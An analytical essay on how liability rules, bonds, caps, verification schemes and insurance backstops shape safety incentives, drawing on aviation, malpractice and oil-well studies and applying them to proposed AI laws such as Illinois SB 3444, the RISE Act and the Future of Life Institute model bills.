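In childbirth, immunity led to slightly more treatment. Doctors performed about 4% more Caesareans on patients who couldn't sue, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*. That agrees with Currie and MacLeod's finding on caps. But on-base and off-base hospitals differ in more than the risk of a lawsuit. *Public and Private Options in Practice*, by Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, found notably better outcomes when mothers gave birth off base.

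### Texas oil wells

Texas tried to make oil and gas companies pay for more of the harm they cause. The owner of a well that stops producing is supposed to plug it, because an open well can leak and contaminate water. Many small owners went bankrupt and left their wells *orphaned*, with no owner to pay for plugging them. A law passed in June 2001 required every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee the state can use if the operator doesn't clean up. The rule took effect in March 2002 and applied to each company when it next renewed its annual licence.

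Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare companies before and after the change. Companies became subject to the rule at renewal, in months the regulator had assigned, so the timing was unrelated to their safety. The smallest 80% of companies cut output by about 5% when the rule reached them. Most of these companies had revenue below about $1 million a year, so they had little to lose in a bankruptcy.

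In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of companies left the industry, up from about 17% the year before, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The appendix also gives the changes in environmental harm.

| Harm | All companies | Smallest 80% of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned wells per lease, among companies that closed | Down 65% | Down 76% |
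| Violations of water protection rules | Down 25% | Down 33% |
| Blowouts (sudden uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) per drilling rig | Down 69% | Not measured separately |

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst records left the market and production moved to larger companies that followed the rules, rather than existing companies simply becoming more careful. Insurers priced bonds partly on a company's past safety and its ability to pay for damage, so the worst operators faced the highest prices.

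The environmental results mostly compare Texas before and after the law. Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison to check for a national trend. The estimate for orphaned wells barely changed, but the fall in blowouts shrank from 66% to 51%. Texas's blowout records couldn't be matched reliably to individual companies, so which companies improved is uncertain. For violations and blowouts, Boomhower also starts the "after" period in the month the law passed, nine months before anyone had to comply. Companies may have prepared early, or something else may have changed that summer, although the other Texas rules from that period were mainly procedural.

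The bonds were small compared with the clean-up costs. A company with 100 wells needed a bond of $250,000, or about $2,500 a well, while plugging a well typically cost $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. In the invented AI example, a small increase in a developer's liability often had no effect on testing. The Texas rule probably worked better because insurers could refuse to cover a bad operator, and because abandoned wells are a common, visible problem whose risk they know how to price.

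A bond can also shut out careful companies. Insurers charge more than the losses they expect, and a small operator that no insurer will accept may have to deposit the full amount in cash. Even with the rule, Texas regulators count more than 10,000 orphaned wells, according to Mother Jones (2025).

### Giving the dangerous work to a small company

Large oil companies often sell a declining well to a smaller company, which sells it to an even smaller one. After three or four sales, the well can belong to someone who has no money to plug it, according to a source in Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Companies in other industries can avoid liability in a similar way by moving hazardous work out of the business before anyone gets hurt.

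Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this response among companies whose workers might fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. Claims could be enormous, and the delay gave companies time to reorganize before the claims arrived. In an invented example, a paint company with $1 billion has a tank-cleaning job that carries a 10% chance of $200 million in cancer claims, so it should expect to pay $20 million. A contractor with $5 million can't pay more than that, so it should expect to pay $500,000 and can offer to do the job for $19.5 million less without being any safer. Like other judgment-proof companies, it also has less reason to protect its workers.

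US liability rules became stricter in the early 1970s. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, a later book chapter by Ringleb and Wiggins, links the change to a substantial rise in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors. The evidence is indirect, because the number could have risen for other reasons, such as new technology or cheaper specialist labour. It also doesn't show how many more workers fell ill. But the finding fits the judgment-proof theory, and it suggests that raising liability without checking who can pay may push dangerous work towards companies that can't.

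### The $75 million oil spill cap

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the companies responsible for an offshore spill had to pay all clean-up costs, but at most $75 million for other damages, such as fishermen's lost income. The cap did not protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules.

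BP, which operated the well, said it would pay legitimate claims above the cap. In June 2010, under pressure from the White House, it agreed to set up a $20 billion compensation fund. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent.

We can't tell from this case whether the cap made the spill more likely, because the cap covered every offshore operator, which left no comparison group, and BP had other reasons to prevent a blowout, including unlimited liability for clean-up costs. The case does show that a statutory cap may not hold after a disaster. As with a cap in a contract, even a small chance of losing it greatly raises what a company should expect to pay. A small operator would have had less reason to worry, because it could have gone bankrupt instead of paying.

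### Why the results differ

Pilots can prevent many accidents themselves, and their own lives are at stake. When manufacturers stopped paying for accidents in old planes, the cost moved to people who could reduce the risk. A woman in labour can't supervise her surgeon, and people who live near an oil well can't plug it, so a limit on liability in those cases moves the cost to someone who has little control over the danger. The warehouse operator that supervises an AI model's robots is like the pilot, while the neighbours of the chemical plant are more like the people living near the well.

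The comparison with pilots is imperfect because an aircraft manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep improving it. If a cap made the developer less careful and its customers more careful, total safety could rise or fall.

Ability to pay explains much of the Texas result. The bond changed little for large drillers, which could already pay for the damage they might cause, but it forced small drillers to take account of costs they had been able to ignore because they could not pay them. A similar rule for AI would matter most for start-ups, or for harms too large for any developer to pay for.

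In medicine, courts also often fail to identify careless doctors. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* reports that injured patients seldom sue, that only a small fraction of real injuries lead to payment, and that many invalid claims succeed. Suppose a careless doctor has a 3% chance each year of paying a $1 million award, and a careful one still has a 2% chance because courts make mistakes. Being careful then saves the doctor $10,000 a year on average. If courts never blamed careful doctors, it would save $30,000.

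| Most the doctor can owe | Yearly saving from being careful, if courts make mistakes | If courts never blame careful doctors |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $250,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |

Liability gives a weaker incentive to take care when courts are inaccurate, so a cap removes less of that incentive. This may be one reason several studies find that malpractice caps do little harm.

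Courts that judge care inaccurately also encourage precautions that mainly protect the doctor. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that US hospitals admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in places where malpractice claims were more common. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with doctors admitting patients to avoid blame. An AI developer that didn't know what a court would count as careful might similarly spend money on documents and reviews that would look good in a trial.

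Courts may find AI cases even harder than medical ones, because there is no agreed standard for careful testing of a new model. In Texas, by contrast, an inspector can see whether a company has plugged its well, so the state can collect on a bond without proving carelessness.

### How closely each study resembles AI

| Study | What changed | Result | Closest AI situation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
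| Helland and Tabarrok | Manufacturers' liability for old planes ended | 13.6% lower chance of an accident | A cap in a contract with a deployer that can supervise the model | Manufacturers couldn't redesign old planes, but developers can change their models |
| Nelson and Drews | Manufacturers' liability costs rose sharply | Accident rate 25% to 35% higher because planes were older | Heavy liability that keeps new models off the market | A new AI model may be more dangerous than the one it replaces |
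| Currie and MacLeod | States capped damages for pain and suffering | More Caesareans, and more complications in some estimates | A cap that protects a deployer whose customers can't judge its work | Yang and colleagues found no effect on births |
| Zabinski and Black | Five states adopted similar caps | More preventable hospital injuries | A statute that caps what injured people can recover | Few states, and injuries far more common than an AI catastrophe |
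| Frakes and Gruber | Some patients couldn't sue at all | 5% less spending, no measurable harm | Full immunity for a supplier that the government supervises closely | Healthy patients, and doctors who also treated people who could sue |
| Boomhower | Texas required drillers to post bonds | 65% fewer orphaned wells per lease and 25% fewer violations | Compulsory insurance for small developers | Insurers had long experience of oil wells and have little of AI |
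| Ringleb and Wiggins | Liability for long-term hazards became stricter | Small companies took on more hazardous work | A rich developer that leaves risky uses of its model to a start-up | Small companies may have multiplied for other reasons |

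## What would the proposed AI liability shields and backstops do to incentives?

Some recent proposals would excuse AI developers from paying for a disaster, others would make them insure against one while the government covers the largest losses, and a few would make them pay the full cost. Most have not become law. The hypothetical developer, whose model might do $20 billion of harm to third parties, helps to compare them. Under strict liability with no shield, it spends $60 million on testing, the best amount for society, if it has $131 billion, but only $20 million if it has $5 billion.

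### Illinois SB 3444

The broadest shield is in an Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, usually called SB 3444. It applies to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing or took more than 10^26 operations to train.

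A developer would owe nothing for a critical harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it until the model's release.
- It published a report at release that summarised its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

The bill sets no minimum amount of testing. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the developer's procedures, and the developer can black out trade secrets. The protocol must state whether outsiders will assess the model, but the bill doesn't require them to. The developer doesn't need either document if it foresees no material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

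If the $20 billion accident meets the bill's definition, testing no longer saves the developer any money, so rich and poor developers alike spend nothing on it. Third parties bear the whole expected harm of $200 million.

The exception for recklessness could restore part of the incentive. The rich developer would spend the first $20 million if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that a court would find it reckless for skipping all testing. A developer with $5 billion has less to lose, so it would spend the money only if it thought the chance was above 40%. Neither would increase its spending to $60 million if $20 million was enough to avoid a finding of recklessness.

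The $1 billion threshold could also discourage developers from limiting damage. A developer whose runaway agent did $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. Deliberately letting the damage grow would probably count as recklessness. But a developer deciding beforehand whether to pay for a fast emergency shutdown might have less reason to do so, because the shutdown could increase what it owed by keeping the damage below $1 billion.

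A developer with a similar protocol would also comply by accepting the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by letting a US federal agency evaluate its models, whatever the results. Such a developer counts as having complied with the whole subsection, including the part about recklessness, so it might argue that the agreement protects it even if it was reckless.

### Is a published safety report a strong enough condition?

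Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give companies nearly total protection from liability for the most extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove.

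The text of the bill supports the criticism, since each developer writes the standard it has to meet. A developer that promises more also runs a bigger risk of losing the shield. Suppose its protocol commits it to $60 million of testing, and there is a one in ten chance that its staff miss a step. That risk would add $5 million to its expected damages. A vaguer protocol with fewer steps would reduce that risk. The condition also applies only until release, so a developer that promised to monitor its model afterwards and then didn't would keep its protection.

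The recklessness test can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway is in a weaker legal position than one that never looked. The government contractor defence has the same problem.

The published report is still useful to readers who can act on it. SB 3444 protects only developers, so the chemical plant's neighbours could still sue its operator, and the operator could use the report to choose a well-tested model. But if the operator can't pay for much of the harm, this gives the developer no reason to test.

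A state can require the reports without offering immunity in return, and Illinois has done roughly that. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which adds reporting requirements, on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). CSIS reports that developers must disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours and obtain outside audits, but that the audit results have no legal consequences. Under such a rule, the developer in the example would keep its existing reasons to test, and insurers and regulators would learn more about the risk.

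### What OpenAI and Anthropic have argued

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. Cutinello, reporting on a hearing, described it as an OpenAI initiative. Until then, OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that would increase developers' liability, according to a Wired article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, April 2026). The company told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

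The second half of that argument has some force, because liability can keep a useful model off the market. Suppose the rich developer would earn $80 million from a model before paying $110 million for testing and damages. It won't release the model, even if customers and others would gain $50 million beyond what they paid. Releasing the model with proper testing would make society $20 million better off. Immunity would get the model released without testing, at a cost to society of $200 million. A subsidy of just over $30 million would get it released with testing.

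Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations told Munis that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", but the statement did not propose a rule for catastrophes. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would require published safety and child protection plans, create an incident reporting system, and make developers liable when their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Its opposition to SB 3444 is consistent with the caps in its own contracts, since those bind customers who agreed to them and SB 3444 would bind people who never agreed to its limits. Anthropic warned investors about claims over its agents in its October 2026 prospectus, so the company expects ordinary liability law to apply to it.

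OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", Miller later reported. OpenAI said it had backed the bill because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier AI safety and a path to national standards. By then, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". The Secure AI project, which opposed the bill, had reported a poll in which 90% of Illinois residents were against exempting AI companies from liability. As the group described it, the question didn't mention the bill's conditions, so the poll is better evidence about immunity in general than about this bill.

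Both companies then supported another frontier safety bill, SB 315, according to Capitol News Illinois. SB 3444 stayed in committee while senators repeatedly extended its deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### The RISE Act

The RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would shield a developer from lawsuits over an AI product's errors, but only when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. If a doctor relied on a model's wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. Senator Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and it appears to have gone no further than the Senate Commerce Committee.

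The conditions are stricter than in SB 3444. The developer must publish a *model card*, a technical document on the model's training data, tests and limitations, and a *model specification*. It can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals about known failures, and update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. The developer loses its immunity for any harm caused by a late update, and the immunity never covers recklessness or wilful misconduct.

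These documents go to people who can use them. A doctor who has to pay for the model's mistakes has a reason to prefer a well-tested model, and a model card shows some of the testing. In the best case, the developer spends $60 million, the same as when customers bear the losses and can see the testing.

The result depends on whether professionals can pay. Suppose the $20 billion of harm falls on the patients of 10,000 doctors, so that each doctor owes $2 million but can pay only $1 million. The doctors would take only half the harm into account, and the developer would spend $20 million. Doctors' insurance could weaken the effect further if insurers charged the same premium whichever model a doctor used. The Act would also leave the developer with little reason to reduce errors that a busy doctor can't catch.

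### Protection in exchange for verification

Several states are considering bills with a stronger condition, which would require an independent body to check the AI system before a company gets legal protection. Fathom, a non-profit, developed the idea and calls these bodies *independent verification organisations*. Fathom also funded the CSIS report, which describes the bills and recommends such organisations.

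| Measure | Who can verify | What verification gives the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Up to five bodies with a state licence | Defined weight as evidence in civil lawsuits | Signed 2 June 2026; pilot starts 1 July 2027 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bodies licensed by the attorney general | A presumption that the company isn't liable for the verified kind of risk | In committee in early August 2026 |
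| California SB 813 | Licensed private certifying bodies | A safe harbour from liability | Proposed; not law in CSIS's account |

Connecticut's law is the mildest. A company could use its verification as evidence that it had been careful, which matters in a negligence case but would matter little under strict liability. Under Ohio's bill, victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, told the verifier a material lie, or concealed a serious risk it discovered after verification. Proof of ordinary carelessness would not be enough. Ohio's bill is still tougher than certification under the SAFETY Act, which protects a seller that hides a flaw it found later.

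The next table assumes that verification removes all liability, costs nothing apart from the testing, and is voluntary. It adds a developer with $10 billion.

| Testing the verifier requires | Developer with $131bn spends | Developer with $10bn spends | Developer with $5bn spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $60m | $20m | $20m |
| $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| $60m | $60m | $60m | $20m |
| $120m | $60m | $20m | $20m |

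A well-chosen standard can therefore increase testing. Without a scheme, the developer with $10 billion spends $20 million on testing and expects to pay $50 million in damages, so it would rather spend $60 million on testing and owe nothing. The poorest developer still finds it cheaper to stay unverified. A lax standard cuts the richest developer's testing by two thirds, and no developer seeks verification under a very strict one. When a developer is verified, third parties bear all the remaining harm.

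The scheme's value therefore depends on whether verifiers keep to the right standard. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2007–08 financial crisis, and would look for a cooperative one. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. These rules don't remove the main incentive to be lenient, because a strict verifier could still lose customers. The licensing authority would have to check the verifiers' work, and it may know less about AI than they do.

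CSIS also argues that an insurer relying on a verification would still have its own money at risk. That is true under Connecticut's law, but much less so under a full safe harbour. If verification means the developer owes nothing, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to check whether the verifier was right.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance start-up that employs Trout, already uses verification while leaving the customer liable. It insures only customers that meet its own standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. AIUC loses money if the standard is too weak.

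The *Great American AI Act*, a draft that two members of Congress from different parties released in June 2026, would make verification compulsory. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would need a licensed verifier within a year and a new check every six months. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. If a developer spent $20 million on testing when the rules required $60 million, 40 days of the maximum fine would cancel the saving, provided the verifier noticed. The fines would apply even without an accident. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on developing AI models, though it isn't clear which laws that would include.

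### Compulsory insurance with a cap

Insurance proposals work only if developers are already liable. Weil and Arnold made this point to California's working group on frontier AI in 2025, arguing that insurance alone would not make companies bear the costs they cause. A developer with immunity under SB 3444 would have no liability to insure.

In 2024 Trout proposed making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a limit, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a limit does no harm if it is well above what developers could pay, because bankruptcy already limits their liability. The limit also keeps premiums affordable.

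Compulsory insurance could also correct overconfidence. Trout suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Suppose the rich developer believes accidents are a tenth as likely as they really are. It would then expect only $10 million of benefit from the first $20 million of testing, so it wouldn't test at all. An insurer that knew the true odds and based its premium on how much the developer tested could correct this, but insurers may not know the odds either.

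The argument for the limit has weakened since 2024 because some developers are now much richer. Trout later estimated that insurers could cover about $20 billion for one company, far less than the $131 billion Anthropic has. For a $1 trillion disaster, a $20 billion limit would cut the rich developer's spending on testing from $120 million to $60 million. A limit above $131 billion would avoid this, but the developer could insure only part of it.

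According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a rule that makes one company exclusively liable typically decides only whom victims can sue, and the developer can still recover the money from others. Unless the law also banned indemnities, OpenAI could use its standard contract to pass the cost back to the operator of the chemical plant.

### Sharing the largest losses

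*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), a working paper, proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for tail risks. The Price-Anderson Act made the nuclear industry share the cost of disasters, which gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. Stetler's industry pool would not cover disasters, so the incentive to prevent a $20 billion accident would have to come mainly from the conditions a developer must meet to take part in the scheme.

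*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is closer to the nuclear model. Its 37 authors include staff of AIUC, the broker Aon, insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though their employers don't necessarily endorse it. Private insurers would cover the first losses, a mutual owned by the frontier developers the next, and the government the rest. CSIS puts the private retention at roughly $500 million and the industry pool in the low tens of billions, while Trout and colleagues call their own proportions illustrative.

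In the example, a $500 million retention alone does not encourage testing, because the first $20 million spent on testing would save the developer only $2.5 million. Whether the developer has an incentive to test depends on the layers above the retention. The table assumes that every developer can pay its share.

| Who pays for the $20bn accident | Most the developer at fault pays | Testing it chooses | Testing that is cheapest for the paying developers together |
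|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays $500m, government the rest | $0.5bn | $0 | $0 |
| Developer pays $500m, five developers split the other $19.5bn equally | $4.4bn | $20m | $60m |
| The same with six developers | $3.75bn | $0 | $60m |
| Developer pays $500m, five developers split the next $9.5bn, government pays the last $10bn | $2.4bn | $0 | $20m |
| Developer pays $500m and 80% of the rest, the other four pay 20% | $16.1bn | $60m | $60m |

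With five developers and equal shares, the one at fault pays its $500 million plus a $3.9 billion share. That is just enough to make $20 million of testing worthwhile, and a sixth member would remove the incentive. The group would still benefit from more testing, since raising one developer's testing from $20 million to $60 million costs $40 million and saves the five a combined $50 million. Equal shares don't give a developer enough reason to do this extra testing, but a mutual could require it as a condition of membership. Trout and colleagues make a similar case for a mutual.

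The mutual's incentives also depend on the point at which the government takes over. If the government pays everything above $10 billion, even the group as a whole would want only $20 million of testing. A pool of $30 billion would be large enough for the $20 billion accident, but against a $1 trillion disaster the group would still want only $60 million of testing, when the best amount for society is $1 billion.

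Trout and colleagues reply that the government is already society's insurer of last resort, because it can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. Promising the money in advance would let it set conditions, such as premiums, security requirements and disclosure. If the government required $60 million of testing as a condition of the backstop, the developer's share of the losses would matter much less. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of what models can do, which no private evaluator could produce. The evidence that such promises are harmless is mixed, and Trout and colleagues themselves cite research that found the federal terrorism backstop created moral hazard.

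*Catastrophe bonds* are another way to raise money for the largest losses. Investors receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes a version for AI that would reward safer developers. If the interest reflected the risk, the first $20 million of testing would save the invented developer $5 million for each $1 billion of bonds, and the next $40 million would save $2.5 million. The developer would therefore need more than $16 billion of bonds to justify the full $60 million of testing. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that investors would know far less about the risk than the developer does.

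### Whether to act before a disaster

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. Government money would cover only losses beyond those covered by the industry's own money, and only after a national database of AI incidents had provided some evidence about losses. Congress would have to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS points to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

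CSIS also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out, but it would still affect how developers behave. The developer in the example would stop testing as soon as it could rely on the government to pay everything above $500 million. Taxpayers would then carry $195 million of expected losses, even in years without an accident.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) suggests that a backstop is unlikely to come soon, since no large AI accident has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. It predicts that they will need enough data to define a trigger and enough losses to show that many simultaneous claims are a real danger. Trout and colleagues think this delay is a mistake, because the terrorism backstop came only after insurers had withdrawn cover and construction projects had stopped. But an early backstop would rest on guesses about how likely large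 losses are. It would be easier to defend if developers bore a large share of the losses themselves and the law set testing requirements.

### Making developers pay for everything

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, with no cap. It covers 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year.

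Two of these thresholds are almost the same as in SB 3444 but have the opposite effect. Once property damage passed $1 billion, the developer would be strictly liable for it instead of immune, so it would have more reason to pay for a fast emergency shutdown.

In the example, the rich developer would spend $60 million, as it would under any strict liability rule if it could pay the damages. Under a negligence rule, it might stop at $20 million if courts expected no more. The poorer developer would still spend only $20 million, because the bill doesn't require insurance and can't make a company pay more than it has.

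The bill also stops developers from shifting the cost by contract. It overrides clauses that limit liability for these claims or send them to arbitration, and voids any promise by a deployer to indemnify a developer. Suppose the chemical plant's operator could reimburse $5 billion of the neighbours' claims, and couldn't see how much the developer had tested. With the indemnity, the developer would bear $15 billion and spend $20 million on testing. Voiding it would leave the developer with the full $20 billion, and raise its spending on testing to $60 million.

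Deployers would owe nothing under this bill, although victims could still sue them under other laws. A small company that adapts a rich developer's model, without training a frontier model itself, would also be exempt. These exemptions would stop a developer from escaping liability by leaving the dangerous uses to a company with no money, but they would also leave the developer paying for some accidents that a careless customer could have prevented. A developer can cut off a careless customer that uses its servers, but not someone who has downloaded the model. The bill would make developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes from downloadable models for five years after release, which would probably discourage some of them from releasing such models.

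The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* also covers smaller harms. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so victims would have to show the model was defective. Courts would consider how thoroughly the developer tested the model, whether people could realistically intervene and stop it, and how well the developer guarded against misuse. Deployers and distributors could also be liable for harm they helped to cause. The bill voids indemnities for developers, and following a regulation or industry standard would not by itself be a defence.

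This is closer to a negligence standard, so the result depends on what courts expect. If they expected $60 million of testing, any developer with more than $8 billion would do it. The bill also addresses developers that avoid looking for danger. Developers would have to keep their test results and incident records for six years, and a court could assume the worst about anything missing. Under SB 3444, by contrast, having no records might protect a developer.

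Software companies oppose treating AI as a product. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told Illinois senators that AI changes constantly and responds to what people type, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment, according to Cutinello. The constitutional objection is strongest when the harm comes from something a person read, such as bad advice, and much weaker when it comes from a physical action the model took, such as opening a valve.
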